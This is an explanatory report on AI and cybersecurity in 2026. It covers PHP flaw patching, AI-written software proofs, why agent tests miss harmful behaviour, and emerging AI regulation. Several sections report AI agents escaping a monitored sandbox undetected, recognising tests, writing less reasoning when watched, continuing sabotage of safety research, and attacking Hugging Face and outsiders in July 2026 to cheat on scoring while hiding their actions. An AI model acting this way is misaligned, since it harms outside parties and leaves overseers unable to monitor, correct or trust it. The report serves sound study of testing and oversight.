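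Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported attacks on targets in four countries, 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government, and connected the attackers to China. Twenty-four devices is a tiny number compared with the millions of computers that run PHP. But spies may value one government network more than a hundred thousand blogs, so the absence of mass attacks is only moderately reassuring.

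Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass website hacks had largely been averted. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because two explanations fit a quiet week. The flaws may have been too difficult for most criminals to exploit, in which case the shutdowns accomplished little. Or quick patching may have removed the easy targets before anyone had a reliable exploit, in which case the alarm helped prevent attacks.

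Haste left one October fix incomplete. On 19 November PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws, including one left by that fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

### Which delay matters most

The PHP case involves four delays: the time it takes someone to discover the flaw, maintainers to release a patch, owners to install it, and attackers to build an exploit. A simple model shows how these delays interact.

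Suppose that half of all vulnerable servers never get the patch. That is roughly what the security group Cisco Talos estimated for PHP, as Greig reports. Suppose also that the owners of the other half install it at a steady rate, so that the number still waiting halves every seven days. Then the share of servers still exposed u days after the release is

exposed(u) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−u/7)

The table gives this share on the day attackers first have a working exploit. The last two columns each change one assumption. (The seven-day rate and the alternatives are invented for illustration.)

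| Exploit ready | Exposed servers | If the number waiting halves every 2 days | If only 20% never get the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days before the patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 days after | 91% | 75% | 86% |
| 14 days after | 63% | 50% | 40% |
| 60 days after | 50% | 50% | 20% |

Installing patches quickly is the most effective defense against fast attackers. When attackers are slow, nearly all the remaining danger comes from servers that nobody will ever patch. AI shortens the time attackers need to build an exploit, so quick patching becomes more important.

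The top row is the worst case, and installing the patch quickly does not prevent it. Its likelihood depends on how long the maintainers take to release a patch, because attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime. Suppose attackers would take 100 days on average to find it, with an equal chance each day. The chance that they find it within D days is then 1 − e^(−D/100). PHP took 71 days from the first report to the patch, which gives a 51% chance. A 14-day repair would give 13%. If better models cut the attackers' average to 50 days and the repair still took 71, the chance would rise to 76%.

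Nobody knows the true average for attackers. But three groups reported the same underlying problem in PHP within 13 days, which suggests that once models make a flaw findable, several people find it at about the same time. (They were all looking hard at the same code, and their tools overlapped, so this is weaker evidence than three unrelated discoveries would be.)

AI can help attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and it can help write patches, but it does much less to speed up the slow steps in between. Calif needed 12 days to show that the PHP flaw was dangerous, while the repair took 71 days, largely because the flaw was in code that nearly every request uses. Reports also arrive faster than people can judge them. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.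 Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team is a small group of volunteers and contractors, and that one of them reads every report and tries to reproduce it before anyone reaches a verdict. At two hours each, those 100 reports would take one person five weeks.

Installing repairs is even slower. An analysis that Greig cites counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 (15%) ran old versions that the maintainers no longer repair. Their owners would have to upgrade before they could install new repairs, and upgrading often breaks old websites.

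### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Defenders would not have to win this race if software were released without such flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported progress towards this in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote mathematical proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are free packages of code that other programs reuse.

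Ordinary tests run a program on some inputs and watch for crashes, so even a billion successful tests can't rule out a failure on the next input. A proof covers every input of a stated kind. Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel, a famous early success, took 20 person-years.

The researchers started with tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source programs on large numbers of unusual inputs. Software turned each test into a precise statement that the program would never crash on any input up to a certain size, and Claude then had to prove the statement. Sometimes the statement was false, and Claude had to repair the program first. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes hundreds of bugs that were found and fixed, all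 of which the earlier tests had missed.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a small program called a proof checker goes through every step and rejects the proof if one is wrong. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs are therefore among the best uses of language models, since it doesn't matter if the model makes something up. Fabrication is a bigger problem for attackers than for defenders here, because the intruders of 2025 had no such checker for Claude's claims about stolen passwords and had to test them by hand.

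The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. It covers 239 entry points (specific ways into the code) with inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It also depends on a mathematical model of RISC-V, a type of processor that few web servers use.

More fundamentally, a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. A payment program could be proven never to crash and still send money to the wrong person. Both authors work for a verification company, so they have no obvious reason to understate the value of proofs.

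These proofs might have prevented the PHP emergency, since both October flaws were memory errors, the kind of mistake they rule out. But PHP is much larger than a typical library, and thousands of websites depend on its odd behaviour. The proofs also can't protect a server whose owner doesn't install the repaired version.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

OpenAI sees the PHP case as good news. It describes a "Defender's Window", in which the newest models find serious flaws before criminals do, and has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders who lack resources. Defenders have several advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one patch protects everybody who installs it. They may also get the best models first. An attacker can quickly lose the use of a flaw if somebody else reports it.

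Attackers have long had the advantage of needing only one way in, while defenders have to close all of them. Defenders also have to agree on a repair that suits thousands of extensions. Anthropic's verification researchers write that standard defences "are no longer sufficient", because AI now finds and exploits bugs easily. The verification company Galois, in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, likewise wants developers to prove their software safe instead of racing to patch it. Both companies sell something that would help, but the table above supports their main point. If half of all servers never get a patch, finding more flaws faster does not protect them.

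If a program has a fixed number of serious flaws and AI finds most of them, software could be much safer after a few bad years. The seven PHP flaws of November could be part of such a clean-up. But new code brings new flaws, and AI also writes a great deal of new code. No published count shows whether flaws are being found faster than new ones are added.

Csernatoni and Pawlak think autonomous agents change the structure of the threat, not only its speed, because existing defences assume identifiable human attackers who work through an attack one stage at a time. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts there, or nearly 90 each on average, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for what an agent does. They want the European Union to monitor agents in real time,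 invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. Around the time of the paper, a US order cut off foreign users' access to two of Anthropic's models, which strengthened the case for the last recommendation.

The point about responsibility seems right, but the paper's stronger claim that AI systems increasingly act as attackers in their own right goes somewhat beyond its evidence. People chose the targets in the 2025 campaign, Mythos Preview struggled against active defenders, and Csernatoni and Pawlak note that the most advanced systems have trouble with long-term planning and recovering from errors. In a few cases, agents have attacked systems that nobody told them to attack, but deliberate attacks by people are a better guide to who is at risk today.

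The gains will probably be very uneven. A company like Apple, with early access to the best models and automatic updates for its customers, may well end up safer than it was in 2024. A volunteer project can also become safer if somebody pays people to read its bug reports. The owner of a twelve-year-old router benefits very little. Sanabria considers such devices low risk as long as they stay off untrusted networks, but if one is exposed to the internet, a better model helps only the attacker, because nobody will write the patch.

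## 2026: why tests and forecasts miss what agents will do

In July 2026, agents being tested at two organisations surprised their testers by taking harmful actions against outsiders without being told to. One of the organisations was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose job is to find out what models can do before their public release. Even careful testers can miss such behaviour, partly because a clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems.

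### How little a clean test rules out

An agent that uses one of 20 tools at each of five steps can follow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences. With ten steps, there are about 10 trillion. The real number of possibilities is far higher because each call also has details, such as the amount of a payment and who receives it, so testers can only try a sample.

If a harmful act occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n test runs contain no harmful act is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 runs, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.03%. If none of the 10,000 runs contains a harmful act, testers can therefore rule out rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but lower rates remain possible. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this limit. Clopper and Pearson published exact limits of this kind in 1934, and *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing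 changes to AI agents, still cites them.

| Test runs without a harmful act | Highest rate the test leaves open | Harmful acts in 100 million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But to bring the last column down to one act, a company would need about 300 million clean runs, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

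The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. They may not, because other people write many of an agent's tools after its release. And someone who wants to cause harm doesn't pick requests at random. If a model complies with a harmful request 0.03% of the time, a person who keeps trying will succeed after about 3,300 attempts on average, and software can automate the attempts. Good testers therefore search for failures deliberately, which finds more of them but doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

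Testers also have to notice harmful acts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about this problem, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports figures from the research in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. In one experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

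The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. But if testers miss half of all harmful acts, every rate in the table doubles.

### The model can improve after the test

A test measures a model with particular tools, prompts and limits on computation. The tools and prompts can improve later, and the limits can be raised, even if nobody trains a new model. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's best performance.

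*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys five kinds of such improvements: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers (as WebGPT did), and model-generated training data.

To compare the techniques, they expressed each one's benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement. If a better prompt helps as much as multiplying training compute by five, its gain is 5. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. When a technique needed extra training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

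So if a company trains each model with five times the compute of the last, a good new technique could make the old model about as capable as its successor on some tasks. A company that finds a model just below a dangerous level of ability needs to leave a margin for this. The size of that margin is hard to estimate because the survey relied on published results and ran no experiments, each technique helps with only some tasks, and researchers tend to publish the techniques that worked. Companies also can't simply multiply the gains from several techniques, since the techniques may correct the same mistakes.

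More recent evidence points the same way but is less exact. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 leading systems and still considered scaffolds a key factor in the progress of the best ones. How precisely people describe a task also seems to matter. In early 2026, around the time METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, agents wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), which would take one person weeks or months. Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, in Planned Obsolescence, suggests that agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on such extremely well-specified tasks.

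That is more than eight times METR's estimate. The difference can't be attributed to elicitation alone, because the tasks were different and the results had flaws. But 12 hours was far below the limit of what a user could get from an agent.

Tests can also overstate what the public will be able to do. UK AISI turns off some of the developers' safeguards to find a model's maximum ability. OpenAI gave some of the agents in its July test far more computation for reasoning than its customers can use. A high score under these conditions is a reasonable warning about later systems, but it doesn't measure what people can do with the product on sale.

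### Models that suspect a test

Tests of how a model will behave, rather than what it can do, can also mislead if the model realises it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test, in which the model acts as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and the researchers see whether it sabotages the company's safety research. If the model works out that the company isn't real, its good behaviour may only show how it acts when it expects to be checked.

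Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. By December, in 96% of runs of one UK AISI test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had written in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

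The 96% figure doesn't show how often suspicion of a test changed what the model did. A model can consider whether it is in a test and decide it isn't, or believe it is in a test and behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic looked for changes in behavior in its own audits by examining signals inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, this doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

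Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it considers that it may be in a test, so that only the other 4% of runs show how it acts otherwise. A test of 10,000 runs then contains only 400 useful ones. If all 400 are clean, the highest rate of harmful acts still possible is about 0.75%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 runs were useful and clean. Over 100 million runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test, that means up to 750,000 harmful acts instead of 30,000.

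The truth is probably less bad than this, because the model may also suspect tests during ordinary work, and its good behaviour would then often carry over. Estimating how much less bad requires knowing how often the model has that suspicion during ordinary work and how it affects the model's behaviour.

UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted to sabotage safety research, and called this its most encouraging finding. But it couldn't rule out that they would do so in practice, because it had tested few scenarios and the models might have recognised the test and behaved differently. Mythos Preview was also about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way, which shows how much results can depend on how the test is set up.

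More realistic tests help keep models from suspecting that they are being tested. UK AISI built software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in the standard version of the software. The researchers also checked whether models could tell records of these simulations from records of the institute's real use of Claude Code. Added realism may not help for long, though, since a more capable model can notice smaller flaws in a simulation.

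Testers usually read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects it is being tested, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. A model with this ability can presumably also reason about whether it is in a test without writing that reasoning down.

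### Forecasts that were too low, and some that were too high

If tests of existing models are this limited, forecasts of future models are unlikely to be better. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a useful example because they were precise and Cotra reviewed them soon after making them.

On 14 January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-term trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought progress might have sped up and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Reaching 24 hours would take a little over two doublings. Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the previous record holder, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, already more than one doubling. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours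 instead.

The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, so the review also relied on other evidence. METR then had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It seemed implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. That judgment was probably right, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so nobody can say exactly how far off the January forecast was, or whether 100 hours was a better forecast.

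Cotra also suggests why extending the trend could stop working altogether. One person has to fix a small bug alone, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide among several people, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. So once agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some might manage the others and divide much larger projects among them. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing six months of work cleanly enough could itself take two months.

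The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also revised its dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had released a new version of its measurements. Any errors in those measurements therefore now also affect the forecast.

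Forecasters have underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies and runs forecasts, asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and experts said 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but both forecasts were poor, and the superforecasters' was worse.

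Other predictions were too high, including some expectations for software agents in 2025 and the virologists' forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were slightly too high on benchmarks but much too low on AI companies' revenue.

Forecasters do not consistently underestimate what models can do and overestimate how much difference this makes in the world. The laboratory trial fits that pattern, but the revenue forecast contradicts it. One person's forecasts from the same day can also differ a lot in accuracy. Along with the 24-hour horizon, Cotra predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 in 2026. GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, so this forecast was much closer than the one for the horizon.

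Some forecasts are also hard to mark as right or wrong. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026, without needing people. In September, OpenAI's "research intern" still needed human direction. If full automation doesn't happen by the end of December, as Cotra thought most likely, that will give us almost no evidence about whether 10% was too high. Judging that would take many similar forecasts.

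The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* tries to separate forecasters' errors about the technology from their errors about its effects. Its survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered harms from AI, including losses from cybercrime. Many questions asked people to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which should make it easier to tell which kind of error led to a wrong forecast. It is too early to check most of the answers, since the survey closed less than a month before the first of the July incidents began.

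### The incidents of July 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, an agent being tested at UK AISI acted against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

OpenAI didn't notice for about a week that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

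UK AISI reacted faster. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the agents within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and describes their "extent and severity" as something "we did not anticipate". The most serious attempts failed, partly because a person outside the institute was careful, and the investigation found no resulting harm. The institute had judged the risks of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it was too slow to revisit that judgment.

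Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. That is 21% of the model's 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such incidents in 44 runs, about nine each. As a group, they clearly did better than Mythos 5. But a model with exactly the same tendency as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time, so nine runs are too few to rule out that tendency in any one of them.

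The runs were also not really independent. At both organisations, agents in different runs influenced each other, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If one agent's behaviour can spread to hundreds of others, a test of a thousand agents may be closer to a single trial than to the thousand independent trials assumed in the usual calculation.

The behaviour also depended heavily on the task. OpenAI's agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a problem that might be impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% were from the hardest 22% of the test. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the setup led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the limits of the task. But agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and misbehaved anyway. Still, a tester who used only easy problems would probably have seen very little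 misbehaviour.

Anthropic had four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched its records, using software to flag 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

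That is somewhat reassuring, but a random check would probably have missed all four incidents. If each appears in one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts would have had about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. In the tests where they occurred, the rate must have been far higher than four in 9.2 million, so an average over all of an agent's work is a poor guide to the few situations in which it becomes dangerous.

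### Were these agents "rogue"?

There are good reasons, particularly in the British case, to object to the word "rogue", which many news reports used for the agents. It suggests that they had turned against their makers or had aims of their own. UK AISI writes that the agent was trying to complete the task it had been given. The agent hadn't broken out of its sandbox, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

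Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe of the OpenAI incident, because the victim announced the breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

The think tank IST takes the opposite view. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the incidents at level 2 on IST's scale of loss of control, because the agents crossed boundaries and acted on real systems without anyone's specific authorisation. On this view, it matters little whether the agents had aims of their own, because an agent that breaks rules to finish its user's task is still a serious problem for that user.

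The two sides disagree less than it seems. UK AISI's word, "unsanctioned", covers what both describe without implying a motive. "Rogue" fits the OpenAI agents somewhat better, since they left their test environment and tried to hide what they had done. But METR and the research organisation Redwood Research found that these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat to get a better score. This is an extreme version of the cheating that METR had already seen in its own tests.

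*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the British test with simulated targets to examine another defence of the agent, that it may have thought the whole test was a simulation and so never meant to harm anyone. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

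Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers count harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model had written that nothing was real. This seems right, since the model in the July incident used the same kind of reasoning about real people. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore does little to excuse bad results, though it does make good results less convincing.

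### Predictions that could turn out false

Most warnings about AI and terrorism are too vague to check later. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues tried to be more specific in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. The paper considers how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

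A falsifiable prediction has to rule something out. "AI will make terrorism worse" fits almost any future, while a prediction about the kind of model or mistake involved could turn out wrong, so people can later see who understood the danger better. A paper with nine such predictions could embarrass its authors in a way a general warning could not, which is a good reason to take it more seriously.

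However, the predictions are limited as a test. They concern how an attack would happen rather than how likely it is, so nobody will be able to score them if no major attack occurs. People will also need to agree, preferably beforehand, on what counts as "major" and "AI-enabled". An attack presumably shouldn't count if the attacker used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in a manifesto, but other cases will be harder to judge, and investigators may never learn what role a model played.

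Nine predictions about one event also provide less evidence than they seem to. If each had an even chance of being right and they were independent, the chance of getting at least seven right by luck would be about 9%. They are unlikely to be independent, because the same attack would settle all of them, and if one detail is right, several others may be right as a result. But nobody has to wait for an attack to check whether developers, distributors and governments are making the mistakes the paper describes.

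## 2023 to 2026: attempts to limit misuse, and why they leak

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order meant to identify dangerous AI models before anyone misused them. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards added by the developer do not exempt a model from the definition, which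 is sensible because somebody may get around them.

The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour. It did not ban any model.

### Counting operations

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the government used the amount of computation in training to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department worked out a better rule, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

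Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token it reads:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, a three-hundredth of the general threshold. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At its theoretical top speed, such a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

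Compute is a poor proxy for danger because it measures the size of a training run, not what the model learned. The developer of a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations on data rich in chemistry and virology would not have had to report it, although the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on film scripts would. The threshold also misses later improvements. If a new technique improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations might match one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ on some tasks without reaching the threshold. Narrow systems can be dangerous at almost any size. In 2021, one designed 40,000 toxic molecules on a 2015 Mac.

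Still, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and two people who count it will get about the same answer. Tests for dangerous abilities have neither advantage. A company flagged by mistake also only had to file some paperwork. The threshold was therefore a reasonable way to decide who should file, though it would have been a bad basis for banning models.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a new order in June 2026 instead judges models by their cyber abilities, using a classified set of tests. It asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. These tests measure danger more directly,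 but they can only be run once the model exists, and the results depend on how well the testers bring out its abilities. The order also might not cover a model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking.

Participation is officially voluntary, but Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. That seems fair, since the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Outsiders cannot easily judge the arrangement, because the government finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and Conner described it as still unreleased on 13 October. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read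 it, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

### From company promises to laws

Companies also began writing rules for themselves in 2023. In a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous ability, describes how it will test models for it, and promises certain protections if the tests find the ability or can't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The frameworks influence decisions, including that year's biological precautions. But the same company writes the promise, runs the test and judges the result, and it can revise the promise when a competitor gets ahead.

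The European Union has made part of this compulsory. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the old American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk. These exceptions correct some of the faults of counting operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this. A company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, still has these duties and must show in some other way that it complies. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine these providers from August 2026.

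California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, but California also counts those used in later training. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

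SB 53 is in force, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out its law to matter well beyond the state. Two newer California laws deal with auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Moses points out that nothing sets a standard a model must meet before release. In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on compulsory outside checks and kill switches.

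The federal government, by contrast, is challenging state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes them as "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance especially hard for start-ups. This argument has some force for start-ups, but a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations can probably also pay lawyers to handle the differences between states.

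China has turned to export controls, the traditional tool for dual-use goods. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website or an app, and it exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Such controls may keep a valuable model from a rival, but they do much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal needs only the model's answers.

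Britain wants an international agreement first. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
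- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

No other country had signed up to this by early December 2026. UK AISI has promised details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a dedicated British law will have to wait. The fourth aim, the one about misuse, is the hardest to turn into a rule because governments would first need a reliable way to keep bad actors out. UK AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

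### What the safeguards stop, and what they cost

All these rules assume that developers can make a model safer once they know it is dangerous. They have several ways to try.

A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering trillions of words in many languages is expensive, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on who is reading it. Filtering also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, since a model trained on little virology can't help a vaccine researcher with it. An agent with a web browser may still be able to look up some of the removed material.

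Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which stops most casual misuse. They collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them, but they can only train against attacks that somebody has found. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Refusals also block people with legitimate reasons to ask. For example, an attacker and the official responsible for fixing weaknesses in a country's plans for responding to a biological attack could ask about those weaknesses in identical words.

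Screening adds separate software that checks requests and outputs. Bengio and colleagues consider such filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computation and some attacks get past them. The software can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. But if developers train a model to produce reasoning that satisfies the monitor, the model can learn to write misleading reasoning.

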